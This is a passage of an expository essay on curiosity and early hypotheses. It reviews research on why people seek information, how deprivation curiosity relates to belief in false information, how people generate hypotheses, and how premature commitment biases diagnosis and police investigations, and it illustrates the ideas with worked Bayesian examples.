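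These students had made a guess before they decided whether to pay for the answer. If any answer would have satisfied them, their own guess would have been enough. They paid to learn the correct one, which suggests that curiosity is more than a wish to have something to believe.

People also pay for information about events they can no longer affect. In an experiment in *Real or bogus*, 55% of participants were willing to pay to learn which lottery had determined their earnings, although knowing could not change the amount. Those willing to pay more did worse on a quiz about online security. Even mice will give up some reward for information that brings them no reward, according to *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026).

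Kang and colleagues scanned students' brains as they read questions, and found more activity in the left caudate, a region involved in anticipating rewards, when the questions made them curious. The caudate is also active in other tasks, and the researchers accept that the scans alone can't rule out explanations such as closer attention, so they ran the experiment with tokens and waiting times. More recently, *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* reported more activity in the caudate when people chose to find out what would have happened if they had acted differently.

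### Risking a shock to find out

In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan tested whether people would accept unpleasant consequences to satisfy their curiosity. The Association for Psychological Science describes the experiments in *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*. In the first, 54 students waited in a room with ten pens that were supposedly left over from another study. For some students, red stickers marked five pens that gave an electric shock when clicked, and green stickers marked five harmless ones. For the others, all ten pens had yellow stickers, and the students knew that some would shock them. Students with the yellow pens clicked about five on average, while the rest clicked about three.

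Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* points out that some students may just have wanted to try one pen of each kind, which takes more clicks when the pens look the same. This should account for less than one of the two extra clicks, because finding both kinds takes two clicks with red and green stickers and an average of 2.7 with ten identical pens, half of them live. Hsee and Ruan removed the problem in a second study by giving every student ten pens of each colour. The students clicked 42% of the yellow pens but only 14% of the others, although they could have learned what both kinds did from one red pen and one green.

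Bored students might enjoy gambling on a mild shock from a novelty pen, which may be more of a joke than a harm. A third experiment used sounds instead. Students faced 48 buttons that played either running water or nails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most buttons had a question mark and about 28 when most had a label naming the sound. Students with mostly question marks were less happy afterwards. In a further experiment with hidden pictures of insects, people looked at fewer pictures and felt better if they first had to predict how they would feel. Like the people who preferred an explanation for the dollar coin, the participants seem to have pursued answers partly because they hadn't considered how the answers would make them feel.

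In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (2020), Lau, Ozono and colleagues showed 32 people videos of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the secret. A wheel then showed their chance of winning a gamble, which ranged from 17% to 83%. Winners might learn the secret after the experiment, and losers expected an electric shock, which the researchers had demonstrated beforehand. In other rounds the prize was food, and participants had not eaten before they came.

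People refused more gambles as the risk of a shock rose. But at the same level of risk, they accepted more often when they were more curious, and in this experiment curiosity had about as strong an effect as appetite. Another 29 people also estimated their chances of winning. Curiosity did not noticeably change their estimates, so it doesn't seem to have increased gambling by making the risk look smaller. In later experiments with 61 people in a brain scanner, using either magic tricks or trivia questions, curiosity still increased risk-taking, but appetite had a stronger effect.

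However, people don't always want to know the answer. Spitzer and colleagues note that many patients turn down free HIV tests that would take no extra effort. *The demand for and avoidance of information* explains this by proposing that people seek information about questions they like thinking about, such as how a magic trick works, and avoid it on questions they don't, such as whether they have an infection.

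### Interest and deprivation

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of curiosity by why people want the answer. Interest curiosity is wanting to learn for the pleasure of finding out. Deprivation curiosity is wanting an answer to end the discomfort of not having it. Ruth has interest curiosity if she enjoys speculating about squirrels and would happily read a book about them, and deprivation curiosity if she can't sleep until she knows what made this particular noise.

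Interest and deprivation are both passing states, but some people experience them more often than others. A ten-item questionnaire by Jordan Litman measures how often, from 1 ("almost never") to 4 ("almost always"). One interest item is about finding it fascinating to learn new information, and one deprivation item is about spending hours on a problem because you can't rest without the answer. Scores for the two usually correlate at 0.4 to 0.5, so people who score high on one tend to score fairly high on the other.

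*Schizotypy and subclinical depression relate to specific trait curiosity dimensions* found that people who enjoy exploring tended to tolerate stress better (a correlation of 0.36), while people sensitive to gaps in their knowledge tended to tolerate it worse (−0.28). Age may also affect whether curiosity feels like a need. In *Age differences in the conceptualization and experience of curiosity*, 45% of younger adults but only 10% of older adults called curiosity a need or compulsion when asked to describe it in their own words.

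### Who believes false information

Zedelius, Gross and Schooler (2022), in *Inquisitive but not discerning*, examined how the two kinds of curiosity relate to errors of judgement. They ran four online studies with 543, 525, 436 and 516 American participants, and published their plans for each one in advance. In the first study, they decided to separate the two kinds of curiosity only after seeing the data, and they used the later studies to test the differences they had found.

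The studies included several kinds of task:

- To measure false familiarity, participants said how well they knew 72 terms from history, geography, religion and politics, 24 of which the researchers knew to be made up. In two studies they also read 40 statements on controversial topics and later had to pick them out from among 40 new ones.
- To measure receptivity to bullshit, they rated how profound they found computer-generated sentences that sounded deep but meant nothing. The third study added sentences of scientific-sounding nonsense.
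- To measure belief in disinformation, they judged how likely eight true and eight false news headlines were to be true, on a six-point scale, and how likely they were to share them.
- Two questionnaires measured intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong. The longer one also asked about respecting other people's views.

The table shows how much each outcome changed, on average, for each extra point on one curiosity scale among people with the same score on the other. Where there are several figures, they are in the order of the studies. Brackets mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

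| Outcome | Studies | Interest curiosity | Deprivation curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of made-up terms called familiar | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (0.02), (0.02), 0.05, (0.02) | 0.06, 0.03, (0.02), 0.04 |
| Share of new statements called old | 1, 3 | −0.04, −0.04 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Profoundness of empty sentences | 3, 4 | (0.02), (0.08) | 0.35, 0.22 |
| Rating of scientific-sounding nonsense | 3 | (0.07) | 0.22 |
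| Belief in false headlines | 4 | (−0.01) | 0.18 |
| Belief in true headlines | 4 | (0.03) | (0.04) |
| Willingness to share false headlines | 4 | (−0.02) | 0.29 |
| Humility, longer questionnaire | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.24, 0.23 | −0.15, (−0.04), −0.07, −0.13 |

Deprivation curiosity was mostly linked to more errors, while interest curiosity mostly was not. People with more interest curiosity also recognised more of the real terms in every study, but deprivation curiosity had no clear link to how many people recognised. The results for humility were less consistent. On the shorter questionnaire, deprivation curiosity was not linked to humility in three studies and was linked to slightly *more* humility in the second study.

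The effects are small. In the first study, people claimed to know about 1.4 more of the 24 made-up terms for each extra point of deprivation curiosity. For the headlines, the published figures imply that someone with an interest score of 3 and the highest possible deprivation score would rate false ones at about 2.5 out of 6 and true ones at about 4.2. With a deprivation score of 2, the ratings would be about 2.1 and 4.1. So even the people with the most deprivation curiosity could generally tell false headlines from true ones.

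Some of the differences may reflect a general habit of giving high ratings. People with more deprivation curiosity also found meaningful sentences more profound and were more willing to share true headlines. When Zedelius and colleagues adjusted for this, the effects on empty sentences and on sharing false headlines roughly halved but did not disappear. Belief in headlines is harder to explain this way, because people with more deprivation curiosity gave higher ratings only to the false ones.

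The researchers also tested other explanations for why people claim to know made-up terms. In the second study, deprivation curiosity had no clear relation to several measures of self-flattery, including narcissism, which is evidence against the idea that people just want to look clever. It also didn't predict scores on a test of reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, like the one about the widgets, so careless thinking doesn't seem to be the reason either. Zedelius and colleagues suggest that people with a lot of deprivation curiosity are too open to information of every kind, which they describe as seizing on new information and freezing on existing beliefs. The evidence for freezing is weaker, since it comes from questionnaires about humility and not from observing whether people change their minds.

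### What the correlations leave open

None of these studies made anyone more or less curious, so they can't show that deprivation curiosity causes errors, as Zedelius and colleagues acknowledge. The cause could run the other way, because people who know less, or who often find things confusing, may have more questions that bother them. In the second study, people with more deprivation curiosity did slightly worse on a trivia quiz, which fits this explanation too. In an article from the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, Schooler goes further and says that people accept fake news because they dislike being uncertain. The data are compatible with that but don't establish it. He adds that deprivation curiosity can be useful, and imagines Einstein refusing to sleep until he understood relativity.

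Comparing people with the same interest score also makes deprivation curiosity look worse than it would in everyday life, where the two kinds tend to go together. In the first study, someone a point higher on both scales would be expected to score 0.20 higher (0.35 − 0.15) on the longer humility questionnaire. The less humble people were those whose deprivation curiosity was much higher than expected from their interest curiosity. A colleague's nagging desire for answers is therefore little reason to assume that they are arrogant.

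### Curiosity and the need for closure

Deprivation curiosity sounds a lot like the need for closure, since both involve disliking the lack of an answer. In 2010 Litman found that interest curiosity went with a low need for closure, while deprivation curiosity did not. Zedelius and colleagues considered his results weak and repeated the test in their third study with a 41-item questionnaire. Need for closure was 0.24 points lower for each extra point of interest curiosity and 0.20 points higher for each extra point of deprivation curiosity.

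Curiosity and the wish for closure can't be a single motive, because people with more interest curiosity want closure less. They enjoy finding things out, so they have little reason to want the search to end.

Deprivation curiosity is closer to a wish for closure, but the two still seem to differ. In the third study, the need for closure was unrelated to errors in recognising statements or made-up terms, so it can't explain why people with more deprivation curiosity made more of these errors. Deprivation curiosity is also a wish for the true answer, while any answer satisfies the need for closure. But if Ruth is tired of wondering, she may accept the first plausible answer as true, and it would then be hard to tell from her behaviour which motive she was acting on.

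### Guessing makes people more curious

Berlyne and Loewenstein both expected guessing to increase curiosity, though it might seem likely to reduce it by giving people an answer to settle on. Berlyne recommended presenting new information as questions for learners to answer first, and Loewenstein thought that guessing and then hearing the answer draws people's attention to what they don't know.

Brod and Breitwieser (2019), in *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning*, tested this with 29 German students and facts of the form "X out of 10". For some facts, the students predicted the number. For others, they gave a relevant example, which also made them think about the topic but did not commit them to an answer. They then rated their curiosity from 1 to 10 before seeing the correct number.

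The students were highly curious about 56% of the facts they had made predictions about and 46% of the others. Their average curiosity ratings were 5.6 and 5.1. These are modest differences from a small sample, and the researchers tested only for an increase. If they had tested for a change in either direction, the difference in percentages would have fallen just short of the usual standard for significance, but the difference in ratings would still have met it. The students' pupils, which widen with arousal, also widened more while they waited to see whether a prediction was right. But the students did not remember the numbers any better after predicting them.

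Brod and Breitwieser also cite experiments by Potts and colleagues, in which people guessed what a foreign word meant. Guessing before rating their curiosity made people more curious than guessing afterwards or not guessing at all. Brod and Breitwieser think this is because people who commit to a particular answer want to know whether they were right. If so, the trivia experiments may overstate how curious people normally are, since Kang and colleagues had everyone guess before rating their curiosity.

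All the students who made predictions knew that the correct number would appear a few seconds later. Brod and Breitwieser say that nobody yet knows whether guessing also increases curiosity when no answer is coming. If Ruth spreads flour in the attic and guesses "a squirrel", she can look forward to checking her guess in the morning. Someone who guesses why two celebrities separated will probably never find out, so the guess may be all they have to satisfy their curiosity.

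## First hypotheses: where they come from and what they do to later evidence

People can settle only for guesses that come to mind, and usually only a few do. Someone who wonders why two celebrities separated may think of an affair or a quarrel over money within seconds but never think of the many other reasons couples break up. These first ideas probably arise in the same way whether people treat them as guesses or as hypotheses. Psychologists have modelled this process both as remembering similar cases and as wandering from one possibility to the next.

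### Remembering similar cases

In 2008 Rick Thomas and colleagues published HyGene, a model of hypothesis generation based on memory. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, describe its three principles, which amount to the following steps:

1. What people observe reminds them of possible causes.
2. They can keep only some of these causes in mind at once, depending on the task and on their working memory, which holds the information they are currently using.
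3. They judge how likely one cause is by comparing it with the others they have in mind.

A doctor who is asked whether a patient with congestion and shortness of breath has bronchitis should also consider asthma and emphysema, because they cause similar symptoms.

The hypotheses people draw from memory tend to be sensible. In *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation* (1993), Weber and colleagues gave physicians case histories that fitted both a common illness and a rarer, more serious one. The physicians' hypotheses depended on how many symptoms pointed to each illness and how common that illness was, so they mostly did not neglect base rates. Dougherty and colleagues likewise found that people tend to think of strong alternatives and miss weak ones.

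People often think of too few hypotheses, though. A project summary from the National Science Foundation, which funded work on HyGene, describes people's hypotheses as good but impoverished because memory is limited. When people have more time or a larger working memory, they think of more alternatives and then give a lower probability to the hypothesis they are judging.

### The animal that never came to mind

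Suppose that on another night Ruth hears scratching in the attic instead of knocking. Before she considers what the noise sounds like, her credences are 0.4 for a pipe, 0.2 for the wind and 0.4 for an animal. These are called her priors. She thinks the probability of a scratching sound is 0.2 if the cause is a pipe, 0.1 if it is the wind and 0.8 if it is an animal.

To combine these numbers using Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior by the chance of the sound given that cause, then divides each result by the total for all the causes on her list. The last column shows the results if she does this correctly but never thinks of an animal.

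| Cause | Prior | Chance of scratching | Prior × chance | Credence with all three causes | Credence if she never thinks of an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08/0.42 = 0.19 | 0.08/0.10 = 0.80 |
| Wind | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02/0.42 = 0.05 | 0.02/0.10 = 0.20 |
| Animal | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32/0.42 = 0.76 | not considered |

Ruth's credence in the pipe is 0.80 when it should be about 0.19. Her only mistake is to divide by a total that leaves out the most likely cause. She read the evidence correctly, did not favour the pipe, and is right that a pipe is four times as likely as the wind.

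She could have noticed that her list was missing an explanation. If pipes and wind were the only possible causes, and pipes were twice as likely as wind, she should have expected a scratching sound only about one time in six. But once she divides by the total, a bad explanation looks good as long as the others on her list are worse.

The omission also distorts what she learns later. Suppose the heating is off the next night, the same cause is still at work, and she hears the scratching again. A cold pipe can't make the noise. If she still hasn't thought of an animal, careful reasoning will lead her from one wrong answer, the pipe, to another, the wind, and she will be certain of it. If she had considered all three causes, she would be more than 99% sure it was an animal.

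Experiments support the idea that shorter lists produce higher probabilities. If people forget some alternatives whenever they judge a possibility, the probabilities they give to all the possibilities will add up to more than 100%. Sprenger and colleagues found in two experiments that dividing people's attention during their judgements increased this error. In a third experiment, they divided people's attention earlier, while people were learning the relevant information. These people later gave higher probabilities, even though they could then concentrate fully. HyGene had not predicted this, but the number of hypotheses people had generated accounted for the whole effect in a statistical analysis.

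Lange (2011), in *Hypothesis Generation*, reports experiments in which people saw symptoms one after another and had to explain them using imaginary diseases. In some but not all conditions, later symptoms influenced people's explanations more than earlier ones did, perhaps because people still had them in mind. They also discarded hypotheses that new information contradicted. So people can give up a first hypothesis, at least when they have no stake in it and can see the contradiction.

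### Wandering from one possibility to the next

Memory alone can't explain how people think of causes they have never encountered. Johannes Kepler spent years trying to fit the orbits of the planets to circles and other shapes before he tried an ellipse. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) point out in *Where do hypotheses come from?* that he considered several alternatives, so his difficulty was in thinking of the right one, not simply a preference for circles.

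They note that people often reason almost as well as Bayes' rule recommends when someone gives them the full list of hypotheses, and make systematic errors when they have to come up with the list themselves. Their explanation is that people sample a few possibilities from a very large number. Applied to Ruth's scratching noise, the model works roughly like this:

1. She starts with a cause that someone has mentioned or, if nobody has, with one that is likely to be common.
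2. Another cause occurs to her, usually one similar to the first.
3. If the new cause is more probable, she switches to it. If it is less probable, she switches only some of the time. For instance, she switches from the pipe to the wind a quarter of the time, because the wind is a quarter as probable.
4. She repeats this for as long as she keeps thinking. Her confidence in each cause is the share of steps she spent on it.

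Ruth doesn't have to work out exact probabilities, because she only compares two causes at a time. If she went on long enough, she would spend about 19% of her steps on the pipe, 5% on the wind and 76% on an animal, matching the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. But people stop early because thinking takes time and effort, so the starting point matters a lot. Suppose Ruth starts with the pipe, and each step has a one in ten chance of bringing an animal to mind while she is still thinking about a pipe or the wind. After four steps, the chance that she still hasn't thought of an animal is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. After 20 steps, it is about 12%.

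The model explains some odd results that HyGene does not. Dasgupta and colleagues gave 59 people the name of one object in a scene, such as a table, and asked them to imagine the scene and estimate the chance that the scene also contained an object beginning with a certain letter. Some questions mentioned only the letter, such as C. Others gave typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain, or any other object beginning with C") or strange ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe, or any other). People gave higher probabilities after typical examples and lower ones after strange examples, even though all three questions cover the same objects and should get the same answer.

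On a memory model, any example can only help, because it adds an object that people might have forgotten. On the sampling model, a person who starts with a cow beside the table easily moves on to more plausible objects, most of which don't begin with C. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues proposed another possibility, that strange examples distract people from the typical ones. This explanation is close to the sampling model's, and the experiment doesn't show that people go through the model's steps. The version that best fitted the answers took 230 steps, although many of these would have been repeat visits to the same few hypotheses.

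One of the effects the model reproduces comes from earlier experiments by Derek Koehler and others, in which people gave *lower* probabilities to hypotheses they had come up with themselves than other people gave to the same hypotheses when they were handed them. This is surprising because people are often thought to favor their own ideas. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that people who have to find a good hypothesis come across alternatives as they search, whereas people who are given one have little reason to look for others. If so, Ruth should be more confident in the squirrel hypothesis if a guest suggests it than if she thinks of it herself.

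### Explanations that feel satisfying

A person also has to decide when to stop looking. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued around 2000 that a feeling of satisfaction helps people decide. She compared explanation to orgasm, saying that the pleasure of an explanation encourages people to form accurate theories about causes, just as sexual pleasure encourages them to reproduce. But people can enjoy a false explanation, just as they can have sex without producing a child.

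Satisfaction can do harm because false explanations can produce it too. In 2007 Tania Lombrozo tested whether people prefer simple explanations, using diseases on an alien planet. An alien had two symptoms, which could come from one disease that caused both or from two diseases that caused one each. If the single disease affects 1 in 100 aliens and each of the others independently affects 1 in 5, then 1 in 25 aliens has both of the others, so two diseases are four times as likely as one. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong evidence from frequencies like these before they gave up the simpler explanation. Those who chose the single disease when it was improbable also tended to overestimate afterwards how common it was.

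A preference for simplicity is often sensible, since two things are usually less likely to go wrong together than one is alone. When Lombrozo made it obvious that two diseases were more likely, people no longer preferred the single disease. So people seem to use simplicity as a clue to probability when they have nothing clearer, and to trust it somewhat too much.

In 2022 Emily Liquin and Lombrozo reported five studies of how satisfying people find explanations. Satisfaction depended on how much people *felt* they had learned, but was only weakly and inconsistently related to how much tests showed they had learned. This is a reason not to stop looking just because an answer feels right. However, people who found an explanation more satisfying were also more curious about related questions, so a satisfying answer may end one inquiry and start another. Ruth might stop asking what made the noise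 and become curious about how squirrels get into roofs.

### Guesses about blurred pictures

The best-known evidence that a first hypothesis can do harm is an experiment Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published in 1964. They projected blurred colour slides, slowly sharpened them to the same slightly out-of-focus point, and asked people what they saw. People who started with a very blurred picture were less likely to recognise it than people who started with a clearer one. In another experiment, people did much worse when the picture became clearer than when it became more blurred over the same range.

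Bruner and Potter suggested that people form a hypothesis about a blurred picture and keep it because nothing obviously contradicts it for a while. If so, people who saw more of the picture were worse at identifying it because they started interpreting it too early. But this explanation has several problems.

Telling people they are wrong doesn't help much. In 1991 Joan Snodgrass and Elliot Hirshman told some participants, after every guess at what a picture showed, whether they were right. These participants should have dropped their wrong hypotheses at once, yet their recognition was delayed about as much as everyone else's. Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, argue that people group the parts of the picture wrongly, and that the grouping persists after they drop a particular guess. They describe a picture of a black puppy on grass with a dark shadow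 beneath it. People who took the shadow for part of the animal saw something much heavier, and guessed that it was a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Being told it isn't a bull doesn't help them if they still see the puppy and the shadow as one object.

Rohrlich and colleagues tested this in seven experiments. Blurring delayed recognition, but breaking the picture into fragments did not. They think this is because blurred shapes still form a strong overall pattern and fragments don't. The delay could last at least 105 seconds, even when people saw other pictures in between.

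The apparent delay can also depend on how researchers measure it. In three experiments from 1978, students tried to identify line drawings partly hidden behind strips of paper. Those who had seen more of the earlier, less complete versions did not identify fewer drawings overall. They seemed to do worse only if the calculation left out the drawings they had already identified, which is misleading because those tend to be the easy ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 drawings are easy and 40 are hard, and that the version used to compare the groups lets people identify all the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. Newcomers identify 70 of the 100. People who saw earlier versions may already have identified the 60 easy drawings, so they now identify 10 of the remaining 40. Their success rate looks like 25% instead of 70%, although both groups have identified 70 drawings.

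This mistake can't explain Bruner and Potter's results, because they asked only what people saw at the end. The paper strips broke up the drawings much as fragmentation does, so the 1978 results also fit the finding that blurring matters but fragmentation doesn't.

*The Role of Cognitive Factors in the Recognition of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli* (1965) found that people who produced many initial hypotheses about blurred pictures were more likely to recognise them early than people who produced few. This seems to conflict with the claim that early wrong guesses hinder recognition. But the same people were also good at combining scattered parts into a whole, which could explain both their many guesses and their success. The study still suggests that having one hypothesis may be worse than having several.

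### Naming a suspect early

*The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes an experiment in which Barbara O'Brien gave people a police file about a fictional crime. Halfway through, she asked some of them who they thought had done it, and almost all of them named the same obvious suspect. The second half of the file introduced another suspect, with stronger evidence against him, but people still tended to suspect the first.

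Continuing to suspect the first man isn't necessarily biased, since the evidence against him still counts. O'Brien's comparison with people who read the same file without naming anyone is better evidence of bias. Just being asked to name a suspect led people to remember more of the facts that fitted his guilt, interpret ambiguous evidence as incriminating and choose more lines of inquiry that focused on him. In a follow-up experiment, people who also considered why their suspect might be innocent showed less bias.

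Studies with police officers found similar effects. Steve Charman and colleagues reported in 2017 that officers' initial beliefs about a suspect predicted how they evaluated ambiguous evidence, which in turn predicted their final beliefs. Karl Ask and colleagues (2008) gave police recruits evidence from a witness who had stood ten metres away. Recruits tended to say that anyone could recognise a person from there if the evidence supported their theory, but that ten metres was too far if the evidence contradicted it.

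Some doubt about evidence against an early hypothesis is reasonable. Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.9 that a suspect is guilty, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that he is innocent. The witness could be wrong about a guilty man (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) or right about an innocent one (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The detective should therefore think that the suspect is probably guilty and the witness wrong, but her credence should fall from 0.9 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. She makes a mistake if she dismisses the witness and stays at 0.9, or if she decides that ten metres is too far to see clearly only because she dislikes what the witness reported.

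The effect is stronger in some studies than in others. When Tamara Marksteiner and colleagues tested police trainees in 2010, those who first suspected guilt rated incriminating evidence as more reliable than exonerating evidence, but those who first assumed innocence rated the two about equally. In some experiments with students, evidence presented late in a case had more influence than evidence presented early. The students did not necessarily commit to an answer in between, which may be part of the reason.

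It is also unclear how much early suspicion harms an investigation as a whole. In 2012 Colin Wastell and colleagues had students explore a virtual crime scene. Those who settled on a suspect early were less successful, but the students chose when to settle, so the early ones may have been weaker investigators. All the students, including those who chose the right suspect, looked for information that fitted their choice.

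### Choices and the weight of later evidence

Experiments on simple perception can measure how much a commitment changes the weight people give to later evidence. In 2015 Zohar Bronfman and colleagues showed people a series of numbers and asked them to estimate the average at the end. Partway through, people sometimes had to choose whether the average so far was high or low, and sometimes just pressed a key. Numbers shown after a choice influenced the final estimate less than numbers shown after a key press. The researchers found the same effect in a visual task, where it made people less likely to change their minds.

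Bharath Chandra Talluri and colleagues refined this result in 2018. People watched two clouds of moving dots, one after the other, and estimated the average direction. On some trials they had to make a choice about the first cloud before seeing the second. After choosing, they gave more weight to the second cloud if it was consistent with their choice than if it wasn't.

An invented example shows the difference between the two findings. Suppose the first cloud moves 10 degrees to the right and the second 20 degrees to the left, so the true average is 5 degrees to the left. A person who gives the second cloud half as much weight as the first will estimate zero. If the second cloud instead moves 20 degrees to the right, the true average is 15 degrees to the right. Someone who pays less attention to everything after a choice will then estimate about 13, while someone who discounts only evidence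 that disagrees with their choice will correctly estimate 15. The second person's judgment will therefore seem sound whenever their first impression is right.

These experiments strongly suggest that making a choice can itself change how people use evidence. The same people saw the same kinds of evidence with and without a choice, so differences in ability or knowledge can't explain the result. Pride and wishful thinking are also unlikely explanations, because participants had no reason to care whether the dots moved left or right. But the commitments lasted only seconds, and they concerned a question that people don't argue about with friends. The experiments show that seizing on an answer can lead to something like freezing even without a strong wish for closure, though they don't show how long the effect lasts.

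### Premature closure in medical diagnosis

In medicine, premature closure means ending the search for explanations before considering the plausible alternatives. In 2005 Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, most of which had injured the patient. Premature closure was the most common fault in the doctors' thinking.

A doctor can reach this point in two ways. She may think of both a heart attack and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and stop after finding some evidence for the heart attack. Or she may never think of the tear, which puts her in the same position as Ruth without the animal. Being more careful about the evidence would help in the first case but might not in the second, because reading the evidence carefully can't raise the probability of a diagnosis she hasn't thought of.

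Even doctors who have the right diagnosis in mind may interpret the evidence as supporting another. In 2012 Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues gave family doctors descriptions of patients that began with information favouring one diagnosis. The doctors tended to interpret neutral details as support for whichever diagnosis they were leaning towards. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites further research in which people's first hypotheses affected what evidence they looked for, how they interpreted it and whether they reached the correct diagnosis.

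However, we can't tell from Graber's figures how dangerous early diagnoses are, because he looked only at errors. Suppose doctors stop early in 900 of 1,000 cases and get 45 of them wrong. In the other 100 they keep looking, and get 10 wrong. Stopping early then accounts for 45 of the 55 errors, even though its error rate is half as high (5% against 10%). But doctors may well stop early mainly in easy cases, so the lower error rate wouldn't show that stopping early is safer.

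Faults in a diagnosis are also easier to see once you know it was wrong. In a 2017 study by Laura Zwaan and colleagues, physicians who reviewed how other doctors had handled a case found about twice as many biases in their thinking when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong. Reviewers are likely to call a diagnosis made in five minutes premature closure, rather than just quick, if it turns out to be wrong.

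### What early hypotheses are good for

According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, clinicians start to generate hypotheses at the beginning of an encounter, when they still know very little. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka observed in the 1970s that physicians did this within minutes. Beginners and experts both do it, but experts have better hypotheses, so they need less time to test them. *How expert clinicians intuitively recognize a medical diagnosis* describes generating the first hypotheses as intuitive and testing them as analytic. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* adds that experienced general practitioners often recognise a pattern before they consciously analyse its features.

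Early hypotheses are useful because nobody can collect all the evidence. A doctor could ask a patient thousands of questions, and Ruth could examine every nail in her roof. With a hypothesis, they know where to look. Ruth spreads flour on the attic boards only because she has thought of an animal as a possible cause, and what she finds in the flour can prove her right or wrong.

Making doctors slow down doesn't reliably help either. In a trial that Geoffrey Norman and colleagues published in 2014, about 200 junior doctors diagnosed the same written cases. The researchers told half to work quickly and the other half to be careful and thorough. The careful group took about 20 seconds longer per case, and both groups were right about 45% of the time. Twenty seconds may be too little to make a difference, but the result counts against the idea that haste is the main cause of error.

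The best evidence that early hypotheses can improve accuracy comes from a randomised trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues in 2015. They had 297 general practitioners diagnose nine simulated patients on a computer. One group received a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. Another received suggestions only after gathering information and giving a diagnosis, and a third worked without help. The early list increased accuracy by about six percentage points compared with no help, while the late suggestions made no clear difference.

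This suggests that the same idea can be more useful before someone commits to an answer than afterwards. It doesn't show that a doctor's *own* first hypothesis helps, since the doctors without help presumably had one too. The early list contained several diagnoses, so it probably worked by adding possibilities that doctors would otherwise have missed, like telling Ruth about animals before she settles on the pipe. A list without the correct diagnosis might have done harm, but the researchers didn't test one.

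Police work provides some weaker evidence for the same idea. Coral Dando and Thomas Ormerod (2017) studied the logs in which British detectives recorded their decisions during serious investigations. Senior officers generated more early hypotheses than inexperienced officers and switched between hypotheses more often. Senior officers differ from inexperienced ones in many ways besides skill, such as which cases they are given, but expertise does not seem to mean having no early hypotheses.

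Guessing can also help people remember the right answer. In a 2009 study by Nate Kornell and colleagues, people learned pairs of loosely related words such as "whale" and "mammal". For some pairs, they saw only the first word and had to guess the second before it appeared. They nearly always guessed wrong, but they later remembered these pairs better than pairs they had only studied. In 2012 Barbie Huelser and Janet Metcalfe found this benefit only when the words were related. People in their study did not realise that guessing had helped them. Perhaps a wrong guess such as "ocean" brings related ideas to mind, and the right answer can then connect with them.

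Guessing gave Brod and Breitwieser's students no such advantage, but a student who guesses and then checks the answer risks very little. The risk is greater when no correction follows, as with Zaragoza's participants, some of whom came to remember their inventions as fact.

### From curiosity to a biased reading

These findings can be combined into a single account, in which curiosity makes people look for an answer, an early hypothesis satisfies them, and they then misread later evidence. Researchers have tested some parts of this account much better than others.

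The last part, that an early commitment changes how people use later evidence, has the most direct support. O'Brien found this effect by having only some people name a suspect, and Bronfman and Talluri found it by having people make choices on only some trials. The link between considering few hypotheses and being overconfident also has experimental support, although Sprenger and colleagues controlled people's attention and did not directly control the number of hypotheses.

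The evidence is weakest for the first step, from curiosity to an early hypothesis. Experiments have shown that guessing can make people more curious, which is the reverse effect. Kang and colleagues told every participant to guess the answers to trivia questions, so their results can't show whether curious people would have guessed sooner than others without being told to. As of 2026, no experiment seems to have varied people's curiosity, recorded the hypotheses that occurred to them and then measured how they interpreted new evidence.

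The evidence from personality questionnaires is indirect. People with more deprivation curiosity made somewhat more errors about false information, but Zedelius and colleagues did not record what hypotheses they formed. In 2005, Ask and Pär Anders Granhag tested whether the need for closure is linked to how people read evidence. Police officers with a high need for closure were less likely than others to acknowledge inconsistencies in the case when the file suggested a motive for the main suspect, but more likely to do so when they knew that someone else might have committed the crime. They did not find this pattern among students.

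Curiosity might even make the list longer. Dasgupta and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues in which people generated more hypotheses when they were more uncertain. Curiosity about trivia often goes with uncertainty, so a curious person may keep generating ideas after the first. The effect could depend on the kind of curiosity. Ruth has a reason to consider the wind and the squirrels after the pipe if she enjoys wondering about the noise, but she may stop at the pipe if she only wants to get back to sleep.

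Researchers could test this by making half the participants in an experiment curious about the cause of an event and asking all of them to write down each explanation as it occurs to them. The researchers would then present evidence against each participant's first explanation. If the usual account is right, the curious participants should write their first explanation sooner, stop after fewer and change their minds less. If curiosity mainly keeps people looking, the curious participants should write more explanations and give up the first more readily.

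## Guesses, working hypotheses and probabilities in place of a verdict

People do not have to adopt their first hypothesis as their opinion. Ruth could offer hers as a guess, argue for it to see how well it holds up, or give it a probability. She would then tell other people more than if she said "I don't know", and she could keep wondering about the noise. Psychologists, scientists and intelligence agencies have proposed methods to keep people from settling on an answer too early, but some of these have done badly in tests.

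### How much a guess should commit to

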